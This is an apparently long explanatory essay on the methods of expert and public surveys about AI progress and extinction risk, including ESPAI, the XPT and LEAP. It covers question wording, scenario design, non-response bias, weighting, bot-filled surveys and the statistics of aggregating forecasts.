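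The XPT defined *extinction* as the human population falling below 5,000 and *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The catastrophe median was therefore four times the extinction median for the experts and between five and six times for the superforecasters. This difference is larger than that between any two of ESPAI's wordings, but here it is reasonable, since many disasters could kill a billion people and leave billions alive.

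Questions that define an outcome by the number of deaths also miss cases where people lose control but survive. Someone who expects AI systems to take over the world and treat people well should answer close to 0% to both XPT questions but might answer 50% in ESPAI. So people who compare the 5% from ESPAI with the 3% from the XPT's AI experts cannot tell whether the two groups nearly agree or are worried about different things.

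LEAP defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. These figures depend on what the experts understood by slow and rapid progress, and the descriptions of those two futures have drawn more criticism than anything else in LEAP.

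### Three futures and no standstill

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described three states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people, and no car can drive itself everywhere. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between them. All three describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it.

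The forum post mentioned above objects that even the slowest option assumes a great deal of progress. A respondent who thought that AI would stall in 2026 had no option that matched this view. The post's author also worries about anchoring, because respondents who see an ambitious scenario labeled "slow" may conclude that sensible people expect at least that much progress.

One of the report's authors replied in the comments, speaking for himself and not for the institute. He wrote that panellists only had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the instructions allowed that reasonable people might draw the lines elsewhere. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and made the answers worse, and other questions, including the one about the Technological Richter Scale, covered the extremes. He added that some panellists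 had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The software part of that scenario looks less ambitious now than it did to the critic. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80% success rate on programming tasks that take a human expert just over three hours, and the scenario gives AI until the end of 2030 to do half of the eight-hour jobs. But the case for a standstill option doesn't depend on the pace of progress, because respondents who expected anything from no progress at all to robots that make coffee ended up in one category and can't be told apart in the results.

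Older research suggests that the missing option also changed the probabilities respondents gave. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. When the diagram left out several major reasons, people should have moved all of their probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it and spread the rest over the reasons still listed. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. LEAP's respondents may likewise have underweighted a standstill because nobody had described it. If so, adding a standstill scenario would take probability from the moderate and rapid scenarios as well as the slow one. A randomised comparison of three and four scenarios would show how much.

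### A share of the panel is not a probability

LEAP's respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. These predictions are not probabilities of the scenarios themselves, but the report first presented the averages as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

A prediction of this kind is a *metaprediction*, a forecast of what other people will say. To see how it can depart from a probability, let p be a person's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of panellists they expect to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share they expect to choose it anyway if progress is not. The share they should expect on average is

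p × a + (1 − p) × b.

People with quite different views of the future can arrive at the same result.

| | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share who choose "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share who choose "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Eli | 5% | 80% | 21% | 24% |
| Farah | 40% | 60% | 0% | 24% |

Eli thinks that rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of the panel to say it has happened even if it hasn't. Farah thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Dana does, but expects many panellists to deny it even if it happens. The expected share of panellists reporting rapid progress is certain to equal its probability only if the whole panel would get the answer right whatever happens, so that a is 100% and b is 0%. Panellists who could not agree in 2025 on whether AI had already reached the slow scenario are unlikely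 to all get the answer right in 2030.

Dana might write 10% instead of 24% if she answers with the most likely outcome, in which progress isn't rapid and 10% of the panel says that it was. The critic gives the example of a volcano in Iceland. If researchers ask what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has erupted, the only realistic outcomes are close to 0% and close to 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not could reasonably answer 100%, and someone who thinks it slightly less likely could answer 0%. Others would answer 51% or 49% because they read the question as a request for an average. Both readings make sense, and researchers can't tell from the answer which one a person used. Election forecasts avoid this confusion by separating expected vote share from the chance of winning. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote usually has a far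 better than 55% chance of winning.

The report's author gave two reasons for asking the question in this form. First, nobody in 2030 will be able to look up whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes and so reward accurate answers. Second, he trusts a crowd to judge the matter better than an individual would. He defended presenting the results as probabilities on that basis, and at first conceded only that the text should say "best matching". These are good reasons for asking a question the institute can score, but Dana's 24% still isn't her probability.

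By 2 December 2025, less than two weeks after the critic raised the point, the institute had rewritten the result. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that reality most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording for both the rapid and slow scenarios, but the original version had already been circulating for weeks. The new wording matches the question, but it can't show what respondents meant. Some probably answered with their own probability of rapid progress, since the people who ran the survey had described the answers that way.

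LEAP has since found a wording that keeps the panel as judge and still produces a probability. Its survey of April and May 2026 asked respondents for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. An answer of 80% therefore means an 80% chance of a majority, not that 80% of panellists would agree. The event is still a vote, so anyone who distrusts the panel has to allow for that.

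The problem of tasks and occupations recurs in the description of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system can therefore qualify without the robots that HLMI and FAOL require, even if it fails on up to a tenth of the tasks and costs more than a person. A footnote in the institute's summary instead defines AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter test of skill. A reader who saw only the footnote would think the experts had forecast something harder than they did.

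The summary's heading also gives 2050 as the year by which the median expert expects AGI. Respondents gave that year assuming that a majority of the panel would agree at some point before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two answers imply about a 40% chance overall by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave 2065 as the date for a 75% chance, which would put the overall even chance around 2057.

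## Whose beliefs do these surveys record?

Most of the LEAP and XPT figures in the last section are the median answers of experts. A cardiologist is an expert on heart attacks because she has treated hundreds of them, but nobody has seen machines take over all human work or drive humanity extinct. Survey organisers therefore have to choose people who know about related subjects, and their choice can change the answer.

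### Expertise without cases

AI researchers know the systems, and economists know how earlier technologies affected jobs and growth. Superforecasters may know little about either, but they have forecast accurately before. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of LEAP's superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Its questions were mostly about world politics in the near future, a very different subject from AI in 2100.

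The choice of group matters a great deal for questions about extinction. The XPT's AI experts gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The choice matters much less for more ordinary questions. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts.

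The groups may disagree more about extinction because people's views on it affect who becomes an expert. Someone who finds the idea absurd is unlikely to spend a career on it, so specialists in AI catastrophe are mostly people who already took the danger seriously. Engineers who build AI also chose their work, and those who think it could kill everyone have a reason to leave. Superforecasters may have learned from years of short-term questions that dramatic change is rare, which would mislead them if it happens this time.

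Among the XPT's experts, 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. We can't tell from these percentages which group is right. People may have gone to the meetings because they had already studied the danger and found it serious, or they may have picked up the belief there. But forecasts from people who read the same arguments and talk to one another are not independent, so thirty of them carry less information than thirty forecasts from strangers. Karger told Rodriguez in an interview that experts within one field had strongly correlated beliefs compared with experts in other fields, and that the tournament had only about ten experts on nuclear weapons.

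Past accuracy doesn't yet show whether experts or superforecasters are more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the questions with known outcomes.

### The people who do not answer

Even a perfect definition of an expert leaves the problem that most experts ignore surveys. *Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer differ in their views from those who don't. For an average, its size is

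(1 − response rate) × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't).

Suppose that 15% of the people invited answer and put the risk of extinction at 16% on average, while the others would have said 10%. The average for everyone invited is then about 11%, so the survey overstates it by 0.85 × 6, or about 5 percentage points. If the two groups held the same views, there would be no bias at any response rate. Researchers can see only the average of those who answered, so they have to test for a difference indirectly.

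ESPAI's organisers collected email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. In a small trial, people offered $50 were much more likely to respond than people offered nothing, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. Grace and colleagues report how many people reached each stage of the survey process.

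| Stage of the 2023 survey | People |
|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

Very few people dropped out partway through the survey. AI Impacts calculated that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

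The 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering could matter slightly more. If all of them would have given extinction a very low probability, counting them would move the median to the answer now at about the 41st percentile, which can't be far from 5% because the 45th percentile is 5%. They may also have left for reasons other than the subject. AI Impacts points out that they could see only the first three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction.

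About 15,000 people, or 82% of those with working addresses, never opened the survey. They could judge it only by the invitation, which described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some may still have guessed that the survey asked about risk, because the invitation named some of the researchers and linked to earlier surveys, which newspapers had covered widely. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of an institute known for its warnings about AI, and got response rates of 8% to 9% for all the logos before reminders. The survey's lead author, Katja Grace, says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation varied too.

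### Comparing those who answered with those who didn't

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

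A difference in response rates biases the results only if the groups also hold different views. Women expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the sample. The number of citations had no significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, but the groups in that comparison had only 53 to 63 people each, so the comparison could have missed a small or moderate effect.

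Opinions differ most by region. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016 and 2022, they also expected it significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. The 2016 estimates were 30 years away for the Asian group and 74 for the North American group. Nobody has explained this difference. AI researchers have no single opinion about timing for a survey to measure, and the combined date depends on how many respondents come from each part of the world.

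Lower response rates in Asia have only a small effect on ESPAI's headline forecast. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 had studied in Asia. If people in Asia respond at 84% of the average rate, their share of everyone invited should be about 46%. Raising the share from 39% to 46% brings the date forward by roughly 7% of the 11-year gap between the two groups' forecasts, or less than one year. This estimate is rough because it treats having studied in Asia as equivalent to living there. AI Impacts adds that people who studied in Asia also gave higher median probabilities of extinction, so fuller participation from Asia would make the results look more alarming.

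### The quarrel over ESPAI

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism.

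Grace replied in the article that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. AI Impacts argues that such funding is easy to find, so nobody needs to please the funders. It also says that much of the money pays respondents, and that it would be odd to introduce bias by spending about $100,000 to reduce it.

Much of this quarrel is about what the survey asks, which a perfectly representative sample would not settle. But Dietterich also declined to respond because of his opinions, and it is unclear how many others did the same. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents, which Grace thinks unlikely. In 2024 the survey's emails included a link for people who wanted to explain why they were declining. Only 12 people used it, and two of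 them said they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to.

People who worry about AI may instead have been keener to answer, but committed worriers can't have made up most of the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is the best evidence that people with a strong interest in the subject did not produce the 5% figure.

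The agreement between the full sample and the subset is weaker evidence that the figure describes the field. Researchers who find the subject silly and delete the survey invitation are missing from both. People who had barely considered the question must have made up their answer on the spot, and 5% is an obvious number to write for something unlikely but serious. If they chose it for that reason, the agreement would come partly from the percentage scale.

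Checks on respondents also can't show who was never invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the six venues left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues had expanded the list from two venues to six in 2023 and found similar opinions at the old and new ones, but all six are technical, so nobody knows what researchers who study AI's present harms would have said. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, also guessed that busy senior people would be missing, and the citation figures suggest she was partly right.

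AI Impacts itself suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50. If this raised the response rate from 15% to 40% and the median stayed at 5%, sceptics would have to suppose that the people who still declined think quite differently from those the payment persuaded. A cheaper version would compare people who answered the first email with those who needed four reminders, assuming that reluctant respondents resemble non-respondents.

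### Volunteers for a long project

The XPT required months of participation, compared with a quarter of an hour for ESPAI, and the XPT's subject was public. The organisers received more than 500 expressions of interest from would-be experts. Two analysts judged the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third resolved disagreements. This screening can exclude non-experts, but the sample still lacks any experts who never applied.

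Many of the tournament's participants dropped out, especially experts. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-generated comparison of two versions of the tournament's paper, quotes the 2023 version as giving a drop-out rate of roughly 34%. It quotes the 2025 version as saying that 111 people, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, completed all four stages. These figures are consistent, since 111 is 66% of the 169 participants. If the tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Some accounts swap the two starting numbers, which would make the rates 10% and 56%.

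About half of the experts left, and the 39 who remained covered subjects from pandemics to nuclear war. The published medians can still include people who left, because the paper uses their forecasts in some analyses. The departures are a bigger problem for comparisons of opinions before and after the debates, which may mix changes of mind with changes in who was taking part.

Like ESPAI, LEAP invites people from lists, but its lists are more varied. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, contributors to leading AI models, staff of policy institutes, and people whom *TIME* magazine named among the most influential in AI. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys. The table counts people by the list where the organisers found them.

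| Group | People on the list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

Policy specialists were about three times as likely to join the LEAP panel as people in industry. Of those invited, 18% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 8% of respondents, so the panel underrepresents the people who see new models first. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. LEAP defines these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risks.

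Murphy and colleagues correct for these differences by *weighting*, or counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose that respondents with ties to effective altruism put the probability of some disaster at 10% on average, and the rest put it at 2%. If the first group makes up 28% of respondents, the plain average is 4.2%. Reducing that group's weight to 14% lowers the average to 3.1%. LEAP does this for several characteristics, including age, continent and employer. It uses *raking*, which adjusts the weights so that respondents match the invited group on one characteristic at a time, and repeats the cycle until they match on all of them. The weights also give each of the four professions equal influence.

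The adjustment left LEAP's main results almost unchanged. That is reassuring, especially because ties to effective altruism, as LEAP defines them, are a much closer measure of opinion than age or continent. But weighting assumes that people who answered resemble those in the same category who didn't. If worried economists with no such ties were also more likely to join, the 2% in the example would be too high, and weighting would not reveal the error.

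### An audience that chose itself

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who heard Nate Soares speak at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. The survey adapted ESPAI's question about AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before the event, the median answer at Harvard was the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%.

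The talk's title presumably attracted people who already believed its claim, or at least feared it was true. Nearly half of them said they were experts or had already heard or read a great deal about the arguments. But that knowledge doesn't explain the high estimates, because people who knew less arrived with roughly the same estimates.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that self-selection is not the whole explanation. They told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. They also replaced ESPAI's blank box with seven bands, and only the lowest, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", was below 5%. Someone inclined to write 3% may not have wanted to call the danger impossible.

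Another question in the survey gives a cleaner comparison because its wording did not change. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The two Harvard groups differed by more than 50 percentage points. The students answered two years earlier, and the audience included only four undergraduates, but time and age seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

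### Who is "the public"?

Surveys of the public have no list of qualified people to invite, so they usually rely on panels. In a *probability panel*, the organisers choose people at random, for example from a list of postal addresses, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. They may lend a tablet to those without internet access. In an *opt-in panel*, people sign up themselves, often to earn money, so nobody can calculate anyone's chance of being in it. Non-response affects both kinds and is the main problem for probability panels. Only about 3% of the people whom the Pew Research Center tries to recruit for its panel end up answering a typical survey. The make-up of an opt-in panel also depends on who heard of it and who wanted the money.

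LEAP's public sample is opt-in. The Forecasting Research Institute invited about 2,600 people from an online platform, CloudResearch Connect, who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, and weighted the sample to match the American population on characteristics such as age, income and party. But almost all of the sample's members are willing to take long forecasting surveys, which a typical American might well abandon. They spend a median of 29 minutes on each survey.

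Choosing diligent people protects against careless answers, a serious problem in opt-in panels. In 2022 Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a type of nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said yes. Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If 1% of people hold a view, and 5% of respondents tick yes or no at random, the survey will report about 3.5%. To test whether carelessness affected forecasts in LEAP, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why the public's forecasts differ from the experts'.

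Researchers usually catch careless respondents with *attention checks*, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree" on a particular line, but AI can now pass them. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that uses a language model to fill in surveys while posing as a person with a consistent age, income and set of opinions. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks in 6,000 trials, for about five cents per survey. Real people also use AI to answer surveys. About a third of participants on Prolific, another paid platform, told Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero that they had used a chatbot to answer open-ended questions. The chatbots' answers were more alike than people's, so they can make a population look more united than it is.

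Some of the opinions that surveys record about AI may come from AI. LEAP has particular reason to watch for this because it asks the public to explain their forecasts and gives prizes for the best explanations, which are judged by both people and language models. Respondents who want a prize may be tempted to have a chatbot write their explanations. Recruiting people whom the institute already knows from earlier projects makes fake respondents less likely, but it can't stop a real person from pasting in a chatbot's reasoning or adopting its forecast.

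## How are many answers turned into one figure?

ESPAI's best-known figure, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, combines three numbers from each of 1,714 people. Researchers could combine the same numbers in several defensible ways, and for some dates the choice of method shifts the result by centuries.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

A typical ESPAI respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues need a probability for every year in between as well, because half of their respondents answered about fixed years and half about fixed probabilities, and the two sets of points don't line up. They fill the gaps with a *gamma distribution*, a kind of curve that statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers determine the curve, a shape k and a scale θ, and the chance that the event has happened by time t is

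F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx ÷ (Γ(k) θ^k),

where the divisor makes the total probability come to 100%. A computer picks the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the person's answers, which it measures by adding up the squares of the three gaps.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points, but it usually misses the third. The miss hardly matters for typical answers. For example, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. But Adamczewski found that the method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1.

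Squaring the gaps causes this. A miss from 90% to 99.98% is about ten percentage points, so it counts the same as a miss from 50% to 60%, although it changes the person's stated belief far more. Adamczewski recommends *log loss*, −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where p is the person's answer and q is the curve's value. Under log loss, the miss at 90% adds about 26 times as much loss as the miss at 50%.

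Gamma curves also approach 100% eventually, so they can't level off at 70% for a respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever exist. Respondents never see their curves, so they won't notice the mismatch.

None of this makes much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski refitted the answers using log loss, other standard curves, and flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the combined curve barely moved. Most of the original fits were good enough, though he says he still doesn't fully understand why the errors in the rest have so little effect. The flexible curves come from a commercial product he developed, so he had an incentive to find a large improvement, which makes his result easier to believe.

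### The mean or the median?

The choice of average matters much more. Researchers can pick a year and average everyone's probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, or pick a probability and average everyone's years. The mean of the years doesn't work because each answer of "never" is recorded as 100 million years. Among people asked in 2023 for dates, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years and the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

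The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether it is taken across years or across probabilities. If the middle person's curve reaches 50% in 2060, then half of the group's curves have reached 50% by then, so the median probability for 2060 is also 50%.

That leaves the mean and the median of the probabilities. Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of FAOL by 2050 and by 2300. For 2050, eight say 1% and two say 90%, so the median is 1% and the mean is 18.8%. For 2300, eight say 99% and two say 10%, so the median is 99% and the mean is 81.2%. The median starts below the mean and ends above it, a pattern Adamczewski found for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in ESPAI.

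The real answers about FAOL are just as lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves show a very low probability and a minority show a high one. For 2080 and 2100, they form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. By 2500 most people's curves show FAOL as nearly certain, but the doubters' low probabilities still pull the mean well down. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843, several centuries after the median does.

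The two averages cross near the middle, so they give similar dates for a 50% chance and differ mostly at the ends. A government preparing for early automation needs the early end, where the mean seems the better guide because it gives a minority influence in proportion to its size. In the group of ten, the median would make FAOL by 2050 look almost impossible, although a fifth of the experts expect it. Adamczewski uses the median mainly because it works in both directions, and he has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

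Another drawback of medians is that they may not add up to 100% when respondents split 100% among several outcomes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives both the mean and the median for a question asking respondents to divide 100% among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
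| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

Murphy and colleagues report means for LEAP's scenarios for this reason, although they use medians for most other questions.

Other surveys of AI researchers have used other rules. To chart HLMI forecasts, Zhang and colleagues took the median of each parameter across the fitted curves and plotted the single curve those medians produce. Their dates differ from ESPAI's partly because of how the curves were averaged. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reported the median answers, the mean answers and the combined forecast in one table, so that readers could see how much the results depended on the rule.

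### One estimate from two questions

ESPAI publishes separate dates for HLMI and FAOL, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions, weighted the questions equally and took the median of all the curves.

| Estimate, 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
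| Both questions, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL dates come from Adamczewski's own rerun of the published method, and Grace and colleagues give 2116 for the 50% chance.

The combined estimate reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI estimate does, even though it includes the much later FAOL answers. This happens because switching to the median removes most of the doubters' influence. The experts agreed very little, though the narrow span from 2048 to 2103 could easily suggest otherwise. For 2048, the middle half of the curves run from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski shows these ranges on his main chart and considers this his clearest improvement on the earlier analyses.

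He wants a single estimate because he expects readers to choose whichever date suits them. He looked at 20 scholarly articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, and he didn't count newspaper stories, but academic readers seem to see the earlier HLMI date far more often. However, the combined date of 2073 depends on giving the two wordings equal weight, and there is no evidence for that split over any other.

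### When answers differ by factors of ten

The mean works poorly for small probabilities because it barely changes when an answer goes from small to tiny. Many statisticians prefer the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. To average two people's answers, a researcher multiplies their odds, takes the square root, and turns the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself.

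Adamczewski's example starts with one person who says 1% and another who says 10%. Their odds are 0.0101 and 0.1111, which multiply to 0.001122. The square root is 0.0335, which converts back to a probability of 3.2% (0.0335 ÷ 1.0335). If the more sceptical person says 0.1% instead, the same calculation gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. With two answers, the median is the same as the mean, so the table adds a third person who says 2%.

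| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 2%, 10% | 4.3% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 10% | 4.0% | 2% | 1.3% |

How much a tenfold change in one answer should move the group's figure depends on how well founded that answer is. If the sceptic has good grounds for 0.1%, the mean discards most of that information, but if 0.1% was just a way of writing "very unlikely", the geometric mean of odds gives it far too much weight.

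Because this method multiplies people's odds together, a single answer of 0%, which has odds of 0, makes the combined figure 0% whatever everyone else answered. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the combined figure 100%, and if a group contains one of each, the result is undefined. In ESPAI, at least half of the people asked for the chance of FAOL within 10 years answered 0%, and in almost any year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer treats them as exactly 0 or 1.

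A single answer of 0% can bring the geometric mean of odds down to 0%. Researchers can avoid this by *winsorising*, which means replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, but the result depends on the limit they choose. If one person says 0% and another says 10%, raising the 0% to 1% gives a combined answer of 3.2%, and raising it to 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski tried several limits on ESPAI's data. When he allowed no answer below 10% or above 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean that ESPAI uses. He finds this limit too strict, since ESPAI itself asks half of its respondents for the dates by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance of an event.

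In the XPT, answers about extinction were so far apart that the combined figure would depend mainly on the averaging rule. Of the 29 AI experts who gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, nearly all gave figures between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. The same group's answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general existential-risk specialists agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. Answers about AI mostly varied more than answers about nuclear war or natural disasters.

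Suppose five forecasters put the risk at one in a million, 0.01%, 0.4%, 2% and 10%. The mean is 2.5%, the median is 0.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. The XPT's published medians, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, are reasonable summaries of answers like these, but a reader who saw only the median could not tell that some forecasters put the risk a thousand times higher than others did.

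### Unsure or divided?

A wide range in a group's forecast can mean that everyone is unsure, or that each person is fairly sure but they disagree. Charts of ESPAI's results can mislead readers about how much respondents disagree, because they show a narrow band around the average curve. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average opinion, so it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

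Researchers can separate uncertainty from disagreement if they ask each person for a range. They measure spread by the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the *standard deviation*. The *law of total variance* then splits the spread of the whole group's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's means.

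Suppose Gita expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and Hugo expects 20%, with a standard deviation of 8. The variances of their forecasts are 16 and 64, which average 40. Their means are each 5 points from the overall mean of 15%, so the variance of the means is 25. Adding 40 and 25 gives a total variance of 65. Individual uncertainty makes up 62% of it and disagreement 38%. If both had a standard deviation of 1 point, the total would be 1 + 25 = 26, and disagreement would make up 96% of it.

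LEAP's experts give a low, a middle and a high value on many questions. Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's values and found that, across all these questions, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within individuals and 51% from disagreement between them. For work hours assisted by AI, uncertainty made up 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in forecasts for 2030, while the standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 points. Experts were less sure about the later year, but the differences between them grew even faster than their uncertainty.

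The reported range also depends on whether it includes disagreement among experts. The median expert's own low and high values for work hours in 2030 were 9% and 28%. Pooling all the experts' distributions gives a wider middle half, from 7.3% to 34.6%. Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled forecast isn't necessarily the most accurate, because pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. They use it to show the full spread of expert opinion, which it does well.

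### What do economists disagree about?

Two economists may expect different growth because one expects AI to improve faster, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagreed mostly about the future of AI and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues could test this because the same respondents forecast the economy overall, forecast it under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and estimated how likely each scenario was.

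| Economists, growth in 2025–2029 | Average probability | Median forecast of annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall view | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three conditional forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. They match partly because the researchers wrote to people whose own forecasts were inconsistent and invited them to revise.

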